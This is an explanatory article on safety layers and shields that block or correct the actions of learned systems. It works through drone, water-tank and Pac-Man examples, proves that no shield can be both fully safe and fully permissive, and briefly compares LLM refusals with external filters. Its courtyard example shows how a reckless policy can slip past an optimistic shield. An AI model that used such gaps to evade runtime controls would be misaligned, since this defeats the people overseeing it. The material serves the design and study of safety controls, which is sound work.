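# Safety layers around learned AI systems, Markov decision processes, and large language models

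## What are a safety layer and a Markov decision process?

A safety layer is a component outside a learned system that can block, change or replace the system's proposed action before it takes effect. The learned system may be a neural network that flies a delivery drone, or a large language model, a program that writes text and can also run commands or make payments through other software. Training gives such systems abilities that nobody could have programmed by hand, but it does not guarantee how they will behave in situations unlike those they trained on. Designers add a safety layer, which is usually simpler than the learned system, because they expect that system to sometimes choose badly.

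Most of the theory of safety layers comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in this field usually describe the system's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that dates from 1950s operations research. They can use its states, actions and probabilities to specify exactly what a safety layer does and how much risk remains with it in place.

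### The layer as a function

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. At each moment, the flight controller proposes a direction. Suppose it proposes north while a building stands to the north-east and the wind blows from the south-west. The drone may drift into the building, so a safety layer might override the controller and send the drone west.

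Mathematically, the layer is a function. It takes the history h, meaning the situations and actions up to now, together with the proposed action a, and returns the action a′ that the drone carries out:

a′ = L(h, a)

If L(h, a) = a, the layer has left the proposal unchanged. A function that always returned "land" would also fit this definition, but the drone would never deliver a package, even though it would stay out of every building. Designers therefore care about a layer's permissiveness, which is how much of the system's behaviour it leaves unchanged, as well as its safety. The most permissive layer never interferes with a system that was already safe.

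*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly this definition for shields, which are safety layers computed from an explicit model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. Its definition is slightly more general because many learned systems choose actions at random. The function takes the system's whole distribution over actions (north with probability 0.7 and west with probability 0.3, say) and returns another distribution. The history also records the earlier distributions as well as the actions drawn from them, because a controller that had a one-half probability of flying through a narrow gap has added to the overall chance of a crash, even if it happened to draw the other route.

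L depends only on what the learned system proposes and what has happened so far, not on anything inside the network that made the proposal. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network and keep the same layer.

### Before the choice or after it

A safety layer can give the system a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the system's choice afterward and correct it if necessary. Writers on shields call the first pre-shielding and the second post-shielding. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods more finely, by what happens to the action. All the methods it sorts start from a check φ(s, a) that returns 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

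They call the advance method action masking. The controller still makes the final choice, but only among actions with φ = 1. For example, a controller might give north a probability of 0.7, east 0.2 and west 0.1. If north fails the check, a simple mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others, so east gets two thirds and west one third.

A safety layer can correct an action after the controller has chosen it in two ways. In action replacement, the layer substitutes another action if the chosen one fails the check. The substitute may be a random draw from the safe actions, or it may come from a backup policy, a trusted and usually less capable controller that takes over (by braking or landing, for instance) when the layer rejects the main controller's action. In action projection, the layer picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the controller proposes a turn of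 twelve degrees and the check allows at most nine, the layer turns by nine. Projection works well for steering angles and motor forces. The distance between discrete actions such as "north" and "land" is less clear, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable measure may not exist for such actions.

Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, but without one a mask can be hard to add. A correcting layer doesn't need a special version of the algorithm because it overwrites the output. Heck and colleagues show how to turn either method into the other. The proposals that a correcting layer would return unchanged form the list of allowed actions. Given such a list, a correcting layer can let the actions on it pass and replace the others with safe ones.

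### How a layer differs from trained-in safety

Blocking actions at runtime is one way to make a learned system safer. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two others: developers can shape the reward so that the system loses points for dangerous behaviour, or they can add a second signal that measures such behaviour and train the system to keep it low. Both methods change the system itself. If they succeed, the network's weights encode what to avoid, and the system rarely proposes dangerous actions.

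Krasowski and colleagues call such methods soft constraints and describe three weaknesses. The reward may leave out something that matters, so the system can score well while behaving badly. Even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe system, because the system may later meet situations that its training never covered. A system that explores freely will also do unsafe things during training, especially at the start. However, soft constraints need no explicit model of the environment, which developers often lack. Krasowski and colleagues consider them useful where an unsafe action does no great damage.

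A safety layer lets only certain actions through, whatever the network proposes, so the argument for safety can rest on the layer alone. The argument holds even if the network is badly trained or hostile, as long as the layer is correct. But layers have errors too. If the model behind the layer marks a dangerous state as harmless, the layer will not keep the system away from that state.

From the outside the two kinds of safety can look identical. A language model may decline a request because its training taught it to, or it may write a full answer that a separate filter then withholds, and the user sees a refusal either way. The difference comes out when someone changes the model. Further training can weaken a refusal that lives in the weights, while the filter stays as it was. Nothing stops a developer from using both. (Researchers on the inner workings of language models also use the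 phrase "safety layers" for something unrelated, namely those internal layers of a transformer, the standard type of network for language, at which, according to *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), malicious and normal queries begin to produce different signals.)

### Markov decision processes

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP as a list of five elements, (S, A, P, R, γ).

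- S is the set of states. For the drone, a state could be its position on a grid.
- A is the set of actions, here the four compass directions.
- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The wind enters the model here: "north" leads to the northern cell with some probability and to the north-eastern cell with the rest.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is a number, perhaps 10 for a delivery and −1 for every minute in the air.
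- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system acts. π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and in modern systems the rule is usually a trained network. Let the policy run and it produces a trajectory: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and so on. If the rewards follow from the states and actions, the probability of a particular trajectory is a product, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out in full:

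p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors with π describe the system, and the factors with P describe the world. A safety layer can alter only the π factors. For example, it can stop the drone from flying north, but it can't change the wind.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each one discounted by its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

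With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting slightly favours reaching the reward sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at the next step. Since the world is uncertain, and often the policy too, a designer tries to maximise the expected return, the average of G over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and this recursion allows one to compute values backwards from the end.

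"Markov" refers to the assumption about P and R that, given the current state and action, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything that happened earlier. Whether this holds depends partly on how we describe the state. A drone's position alone is not enough if the drone has momentum, because its next position also depends on its speed. Adding speed to the state fixes this. If the state is the entire history, the assumption always holds, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. However, the state space may then be far too large to work with, since hardly any history occurs twice.

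Under this assumption, if P and R stay the same over time and future rewards are discounted, some policy that considers only the current state is as good as any policy that remembers the past. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the policy may also need to know how many steps are left. This holds for maximising reward, but not necessarily when there is also a limit on total risk.

### Three states and four policies

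A small example from Heck and colleagues shows that difference. It has three ordinary states, s0, s1 and s2, and one bad state. The system starts in s0.

From s0, the action alpha leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to s1, while beta always leads to s1. From s1, the action gamma (unrelated to the discount factor γ) leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to s2, while delta always leads to s2. From s2, there is no choice of action, and the run reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends well. This could represent a drone flight in three legs. On each of the first two, the drone can squeeze between buildings or go around them, but on the last it has to squeeze between them.

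We can find the total risk by working backwards from s2, where the risk is 0.1. With delta, the risk from s1 is also 0.1, because delta adds no risk. With gamma, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because the drone crashes at once with probability 0.1 and still has to fly the last leg with probability 0.9. Repeating this step from s0 gives the four totals.

| Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Calculation | Total risk |
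|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | gamma | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 | 0.271 |
| alpha | delta | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.19 |
| beta | gamma | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| beta | delta | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total in the first row is less than 0.3 because a drone that has crashed on the first leg cannot crash again on the second. The same numbers can be found more quickly by multiplying the chances of survival and subtracting the result from 1, which for three risky legs gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. These totals are also values in the sense of the previous section. If entering the bad state counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and there is no discount, the expected total is the probability of a crash.

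No policy can have a risk below 0.1 or above 0.271, and random policies fall in between. A system that tosses a fair coin to choose between alpha and beta and then takes delta has a risk of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145.

Suppose a layer at s1 has to decide whether to allow gamma. The state and the immediate danger are the same whether the system arrived by alpha or by beta, but the policy's total is 0.271 if it took alpha and 0.19 if it took beta. Any limit of at least 0.19 but below 0.271 would permit the policy that takes beta and then gamma, and forbid the one that takes alpha and then gamma. A layer that received only the current state could not tell the two policies apart, so the general definition of a layer includes the history as an input.

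### Budgets, hidden states and single choices

A constrained MDP adds a safety cost alongside the reward. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a fixed budget, d. Suppose the shortcuts alpha and gamma each earn a reward of 1 when taken, and everything else earns nothing. Without a constraint, the best policy takes both shortcuts, for an expected reward of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and a risk of 0.271. If the budget for risk is 0.2, the best remaining policy of the four in the table takes a single shortcut and earns 1. But a policy that takes alpha and then chooses gamma 12% of the time also stays just within the budget, and it earns about 1.11. So the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. The budget applies to the average over many runs, so it does not guarantee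 that any single run will be safe.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the system cannot see the true state and must infer it from observations. Murphy's example is a robot whose camera shows a door in a building with many doors, each of which calls for a different action. In principle, the robot should keep a probability for every state it might be in, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new observation, and act on the result. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable", so practical systems approximate it, often by using recent history as input. A safety layer has the same problem if it has no more information than the system does.

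A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem in which an agent sees a context, chooses one action, and receives a reward. In online advertising, a standard application, the context is the web page a visitor is reading, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. Gazi and colleagues treat the contextual bandit as an MDP with a horizon of one. The choice does not affect which context comes next, so it cannot create risk at a later step, and a safety layer can assess each choice on its own.

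### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program around it draws one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws an end marker. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers adjust the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but doesn't reliably do what people ask. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the model on example answers written by people. People then judge the model's own outputs, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate those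 judgements. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward model's scores to update the language model, making the kinds of outputs people preferred more probable. The process can then repeat with new judgements. In this description, the language model's network is the policy and the tokens are its actions, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that one can also treat a whole response as a single action in a contextual bandit. If the people judging the outputs mark down harmful answers, the model learns to produce fewer of them, but this trained-in safety doesn't determine what happens to the harmful answers it still writes.

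## How does a safety layer decide which actions to block?

Engineers build a shield by computing which actions are acceptable in each state of their model of the environment. The earliest shields block any action that could end badly, however unlikely that is. Later ones allow actions that carry a small risk, and guarantees are much harder to give for these shields.

### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extends shielding, which Bloem and others proposed in 2015 for conventional control systems, to systems that learn. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning controller opens and closes the inflow valve and looks for the pattern that uses the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

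The engineers write this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Here G means "at every moment", X means "one step later" and ∧ means "and". The last part requires the valve to stay closed for two more seconds after the first closed one, and the full requirement has a matching part for opening. A classical shield can enforce only requirements that are safety requirements in the technical sense, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety requirement, but "the tank is eventually full" is not, because the tank could always fill up later. Software can translate a safety requirement into an automaton, a state machine that tracks the observations and actions and enters an error state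 when they break the requirement.

Next, the engineers describe how the tank can behave. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. This rough description, called the abstraction, contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It must include everything the real tank might do and may include more.

The automaton and the abstraction together define a game between the system and its environment. On each turn, the environment picks an observation, such as a new water level, and then the system picks an action. The environment can pick any observation the abstraction permits, however unlikely. The system loses if the game reaches the error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

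An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever. It starts with every state except the error state. It then deletes each state in which some observation would leave the system with no action that keeps it inside the set. Deleting one state can remove another state's last safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. For example, a car going too fast to stop before a cliff is outside the winning region even though it has not crashed yet.

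The shield allows an action if it leads to a state in the winning region, and blocks it otherwise. For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in with no outflow, so from 94 the level could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because up to 3 litres could drain away during three seconds with the valve closed.

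At runtime the shield checks only the current state and the proposed action, but this is enough to guarantee safety for the whole run. The run starts in the winning region, where by construction every state has at least one allowed action for each observation, and every allowed action leads to another state in the region. So the system never leaves the region and always has an allowed action.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation afterward. In at least one environment that fits the abstraction, the moves that force the violation have positive probability, so allowing the action would carry some risk whatever the system did later. Some blocks are unnecessary if the real tank is milder than the abstraction, for example if its outflow never drops to zero. It is worse if the tank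 behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, because the guarantee then no longer applies.

In the experiments, the calculations took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs. In another experiment, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without one.

### Blocking relative to the smallest achievable risk

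Absolute safety is often impossible. In the three-leg drone flight from the previous section, the last leg always carries a crash risk of 0.1, so the winning region contains no starting point. Even where zero risk is possible, a classical shield may block most of the actions a useful system would take, because it treats a one-in-a-million risk of an accident the same as a certain accident.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore put the probabilities back. Their shield uses model checking, a family of methods that compute whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a requirement. For each state s, let V_min(s) be the smallest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. It equals 1 in a bad state. For each action a, let Q_min(s, a) be the risk if the system takes a now and then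 behaves as safely as possible:

Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_min(s′), summed over the next states s′

V_min(s) is the smallest of these values over all actions. The shield allows action a if

strictness × Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where the strictness is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At 1, only the safest actions pass. At 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the smallest achievable risk, and at 0 everything passes. A fixed limit on each action's risk could leave a system in a dangerous state with nothing to do. Under the relative rule the safest action always passes.

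However, this rule does not limit the total risk. Suppose the drone's operator accepts a total risk of 0.2. Of the four policies in the earlier table, only the one that takes both shortcuts, alpha and then gamma, exceeds this limit, with a risk of 0.271. Q_min is 0.19 for each shortcut and 0.1 for each alternative, beta at the start and delta at s1. The ratio of 0.1 to 0.19 is about 0.53. If the strictness is above this ratio, the shield blocks both shortcuts, even for a policy that would take only one and stay within the limit. If the strictness is below it, the shield allows both, and the total risk can reach 0.271. No setting blocks only the policy that exceeds the limit, because the rule ignores whether the drone reached s1 by alpha or by beta.

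Because Q_min measures the risk of an action by assuming that every later choice is the safest one, Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still cause a violation with high probability. They also consider assuming the worst about all later choices and imposing a fixed limit. This would give a guarantee, but it might leave some states with no allowed action and restrict the system too much to be useful.

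They tested the relative rule on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the learning player collects dots and must avoid ghosts. A full model has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records whether each dot has been eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. This was still far too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and computed the shield piece by piece, which took up to about six hours on one processor core. Over 300 training games with one ghost on a small board, the player won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts on a larger board, the shield raised the share of wins only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the player never won, with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop several ghosts from encircling the player.

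### Keeping count of the risk

To enforce a limit on total risk, a shield has to record how much risk the policy has already taken. Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk of a history h together with the next choice d:

irisk(h, d) = Σ Pr(h up to step k) × (Q_min(s_k, d_k+1) − V_min(s_k)), summed over k = 0, …, t

Here s_k is the state at step k, d_k+1 is the policy's choice there, and the last term uses the new choice d at the current state. The bracket is the extra risk of the choice at that step compared with the safest one. If the choice is random, Q_min is the average over the actions it might produce. The factor in front is the probability of reaching step k along this path, so a danger the drone rarely meets adds little to the total.

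Even the safest policy has a risk of 0.1 at take-off, so the operator's limit of 0.2 leaves a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for extra risk. Taking alpha uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of this budget. The drone then reaches s1 with probability 0.9, and gamma would add 0.9 × (0.19 − 0.1) = 0.081. The total would be 0.171, which exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks gamma and the drone takes delta. (Adding the unavoidable 0.1 gives 0.271, the total risk computed earlier for alpha and gamma.) Taking beta uses none of the budget, and the drone reaches s1 with certainty. Gamma then adds only 0.09, so the shield allows it.

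The rule also handles the random policy from the previous section that takes alpha and then chooses gamma 12% of the time. Its extra risk is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.09, or just under 0.1, so the shield does not block it.

But the count can fail when a policy chooses its first action at random. Suppose the drone takes alpha or beta with probability one half each, which adds 0.045 to the count, and always proposes gamma at s1. If it took alpha, the probability of this path to s1 is 0.45, so gamma adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, bringing the count to 0.0855. If it took beta, gamma adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, bringing the count to 0.09. Both counts are below the budget, so the shield allows gamma either way. The policy's total risk is then 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which exceeds the limit. The count fails because on each path it includes the risk taken on that path but not the risk the policy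 would have taken on the other.

### Why no shield can do both

Heck and colleagues prove that no formula can fix this. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

The proof needs only five states, which can be illustrated with a drone flight: the start, a left courtyard, a right courtyard, a safe end and a crash. The drone takes off and drifts on the wind into one of the courtyards, with probability one half each. In either courtyard it can turn back, which is safe, or fly on, which always ends in a crash. The limit in this example is 0.5.

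Consider three policies:

- The left policy flies on in the left courtyard and turns back in the right one. Its risk is 0.5, so it is safe.
- The right policy does the reverse, and it is safe too.
- The reckless policy flies on in both courtyards and crashes with probability 1.

Suppose a shield never changes the actions of a safe policy. When the left policy reaches the left courtyard and proposes to fly on, the shield must allow it. The reckless policy arrives there with the same history and the same proposal, so the shield receives the same input and must return the same output. The same argument with the right policy shows that the shield must also let the reckless policy fly on in the right courtyard. The shield therefore never changes the reckless policy's actions, and the reckless policy crashes every time. So a shield that never changes the actions of a safe policy cannot make every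 policy safe.

The same construction works for other limits if some flights end before they reach the courtyards. For a limit of 0.2, the drone drifts into the courtyards with probability 0.4 and otherwise lands safely. For a limit of 0.8, it crashes at take-off with probability 0.6 and otherwise drifts into the courtyards. The construction fails only for a limit of zero, because then a single risky choice on a single path already makes the policy unsafe, and the classical shield achieves both aims.

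The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other courtyard, and neither a perfect model of the environment nor more computing power would provide it. An engineer with access to the whole policy could work it out, but the layer would then depend on that policy's network and need a new check after every retraining. Engineers who want a layer that works with any policy have to give up either some safety or some permissiveness.

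### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues call the rule that compares incurred risk with the budget the optimistic shield, because it assumes the policy would have added no extra risk on the paths it did not take. This shield never interferes with a safe policy. In a task of fixed length, the extra risk summed over all paths equals the policy's total risk minus the smallest achievable risk. A single run includes only some of the terms in that sum, and none of the terms is negative, so a safe policy's incurred risk never exceeds the budget.

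The safety guarantee is weak, though, because the choices the shield has allowed so far on a run only have to be consistent with some safe policy, which may not be the drone's actual policy. In the courtyards, flying on uses exactly the budget on either side (0.5 × 1 = 0.5), so the shield doesn't block the reckless policy.

The pessimistic shield starts from the largest possible risk, V_max, and restricts the policy until its choices have reduced that risk enough. It adds up how much safer each choice is than the most dangerous one, again weighted by the probability of reaching that point. In the three-leg flight, the largest possible risk is 0.271, so the reductions must total 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the shield stops restricting the policy. Alpha is the most dangerous choice at the start and gives no reduction, so the shield replaces it with beta. Beta reduces the risk by 0.271 − 0.19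 = 0.081, which is enough, and the drone may then take gamma. Every policy that comes through this shield is safe, but the shield blocks alpha even for a policy that would have followed it with delta and kept the risk at 0.19. It also stops the drone from flying on in either courtyard.

Saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield keeps every policy within the limit, but would no longer do so if it left even one more policy unchanged. In the courtyard example, a shield that lets the drone fly on only in the left courtyard is saturated, and so is one that lets it fly on only in the right courtyard. A saturated shield can also divide the risk by letting the drone fly on with probability up to 0.3 in the left courtyard and 0.7 in the right, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each leaves unchanged some policies that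 the others change. They all meet the safety limit, so the designer has to decide where the system may take risks.

The optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield allows. This makes it unsafe, because it lets the drone use the same budget once on the left and again on the right. Every saturated shield allows everything that the pessimistic shield allows.

### Building a shield from recorded choices

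Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, so they build shields that move towards saturation. Their algorithm starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a list of choices that the policy has made or proposed, each with the history that led up to it. For each one, it computes the worst risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed this choice too. If that risk stays within the limit, the algorithm allows the choice. In the courtyard example, "fly on in the left one" comes first and raises the worst risk to 0.5, so the algorithm allows it. "Fly on in the right one" would then raise the risk to 1, so the algorithm rejects it. If the order were reversed, the algorithm would allow flying on in the right courtyard and reject it in the left.

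The offline version of the construction takes the list from an existing log. The online version expands the shield while the system operates. During the first episode the shield allows only the safest actions, and after each episode the algorithm tries to add the choices that came up in it. The shield therefore always blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up.

The shield must wait until an episode ends to allow new choices, because adding them mid-run would break the guarantee. Suppose it didn't wait, and the wind pushed a drone to the left. The shield would then let the drone fly on through the left courtyard. If the wind had pushed the drone right, the shield would have let it fly on there instead, because the left courtyard would not have been on the list of allowed choices. The drone would crash in either case, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

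Heck and colleagues compared these shields with older ones on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a battery-powered device that must serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). The table shows results for a greedy agent, which pursues reward and disregards safety, under a risk limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The relative shield here is an additive version of Jansen and colleagues' rule. It uses the difference from the smallest achievable risk instead of the ratio.

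| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical | Relative (additive) | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0 / 2.0% | 0.125 / 73.5% | 0.125 / 93.6% | 0.125 / 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.062 / 87.0% | 0.097 / 90.8% |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0 / 20.7% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 53.8% | 0.200 / 65.6% |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0 / 16.0% | 0.139 / 91.5% | 0.197 / 73.3% | 0.200 / 74.3% |

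The relative shield did nothing in two tasks and let the agent exceed the limit. In the large drone task it had less risk and blocked fewer choices than the new shields, but its rule did not guarantee this. The ratio version did even worse. Zero risk was achievable in all four tasks, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the ratio version allowed no more than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative to be much use, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive rule.

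The constructed shields stayed within the limit, as the theory guarantees, but they also interfered with policies that were already safe. A timid agent in the small drone task had a risk of only 0.014 without any shield, yet the offline shield still changed about 14% of its choices. Some interference is unavoidable, given the impossibility theorem, and some comes from the need for data. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. A memoryless version, which approves choices based only on the current state, left 81% of the random agent's choices unchanged, compared with 72% for the version with memory. With the greedy agent in that task, the memoryless version left only 24% unchanged, compared with 66%.

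Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps. But the models were small and matched the simulated worlds exactly.

### Computing risks while the system runs

A shield needs risk values such as V_min for the states that the system visits. Engineers can compute them all in advance and store them in a table, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute the values during operation instead. (They use "online" for the timing of the risk calculation, whereas Heck and colleagues use it for a shield that grows from episode to episode.)

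Their method relies on the fact that many systems do not have to decide at every step. A service robot in a factory corridor has nothing to choose until it reaches the next junction. While it drives, the shield builds a small MDP of the near future and computes the risk of each route from that junction before the robot arrives. Other vehicles move in the meantime, so the calculation has to cover every position they might be in by then. The shield never analyses states that the robot doesn't approach, which makes the method suitable for large or changing environments.

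Because the shield computes risk over a fixed number of steps, it can miss a danger that lies beyond them, such as the encircling ghosts in Pac-Man. Könighofer and colleagues also keep the relative rule for blocking, so their shield still doesn't limit total risk.

But looking further ahead is not always better. Jansen and colleagues point out that in a system that runs forever, the probability of an eventual accident is often 1, so all actions look equally bad. Errors in the model also accumulate as the horizon grows.

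### Carrying the budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get a strict limit on total risk by changing what the policy has to decide. They attach a number q, the safety level, to every state. It is the largest risk of reaching a bad state that the policy may still run from there. At the start, q equals the overall limit. At each step the policy chooses an action and also assigns a safety level to every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

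- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No state receives a level below the smallest risk achievable from it.

In the three-leg flight with a limit of 0.2, the drone starts with q = 0.2. The crash state must have level 1, since its risk is 1. If the drone takes alpha, the level ℓ at s1 must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ℓ ≤ 0.2, so ℓ is at most about 0.111. Gamma has a risk of 0.19, so the drone cannot always take it, but it can mix gamma with delta if it takes gamma at most about 12% of the time. Taking gamma as often as allowed gives the random policy that was best under this limit in the previous section. After beta, the level at s1 can be the full 0.2, so the drone can always take gamma.

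As with the water tank, the check is local, because the safety level contains all the information about the past that the shield needs.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the shield now has the information that was missing before. In the courtyard example, the drone starts with a safety level of 0.5. Before the wind blows, the policy must divide this level between the two sides, for instance with 1 on the left and 0 on the right, or 0.5 on each. However, the layer no longer works with every policy. A network that outputs only flight directions would need an additional output for the safety levels and would have to learn how to use them.

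Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that bases its choices on the current state and safety level stays within the limit during and after training. They also prove that, if the smallest achievable risks are exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP.

Earlier methods with such strict guarantees relied on linear programming, a general technique for optimising under constraints, which becomes slow on large models. The new method uses value iteration, which starts with a rough risk estimate for each state and repeatedly refines it using the estimates for the states that can follow. Plain value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early makes states look safer than they are. The new method therefore uses a variant that also produces an upper bound, and builds the shield from that bound.

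The experiments covered a media-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning a policy under a safety constraint. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially where the safe route was a long detour.

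All this requires knowing the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. The rewards need not be known. In Pac-Man, for example, the model can ignore the coins but has to include how the ghost moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that most shielding methods share it. They suggest that a later version could start from a cautious estimate of the safety dynamics and recompute the shield as the estimate improves.

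## How is a safety layer built when the environment is continuous or unknown?

The shields in the previous section work through a finite list of states and actions, and most of them need exact transition probabilities. But a robot arm's motor forces can take any value within a range, so a shield cannot check them one by one, and engineers may not know exactly how the arm will respond to a given force. A safety layer can use formulas instead of lists when actions are continuous. If the environment is unknown, the layer has to estimate a model from data, and its guarantees then depend on those data.

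### A learned correction for continuous actions

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced the term "safety layer" to deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). Their safety layer is one extra layer on top of the policy network that corrects the network's output. They had physical systems in mind, such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. They call each such quantity a safety signal.

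The layer has to predict what a proposed action will do to the signal one step later. It uses a model that is linear in the action:

next signal ≈ c + g · a

Here c is the current signal, a is the action, and g is a list of slopes, one for each component of the action. A small neural network computes the slopes from the current state, so the effect of an action can differ from state to state. Training the network requires only a log of states, actions and next states. The policy that produced the log can be unknown, which is useful because logs often come from human operators or old control software.

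If the predicted signal is within the limit C, the action passes. Otherwise the layer looks for the closest action whose predicted signal meets the limit, which is action projection in the terms of the first section. Because the model is linear, the answer is a formula:

λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

corrected action = a − λg

Suppose the policy proposes an action of 0.8, the current signal is 0.5, the slope is 1 and the limit is 1. The predicted signal is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. So λ = 0.3, and the layer reduces the action to 0.5, which brings the predicted signal down to 1. If the slope were 2, the predicted signal would be 2.1, and the layer would reduce the action to 0.25.

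With several signals, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is exact if at most one limit forces a change to the action. That assumption can fail in a corner. Suppose a robot proposes (0.8, 0.8), and two walls each limit one component to 0.5. The formula reduces one component to 0.5 and leaves the other at 0.8, so the robot still moves too fast towards one of the walls. Dalal and colleagues say that usually only one obstacle is closest, and they saw no problems near corners in their experiments. Engineers can merge the two distances into one signal by taking the smaller, or run a general optimisation program at every step, which takes more computing time.

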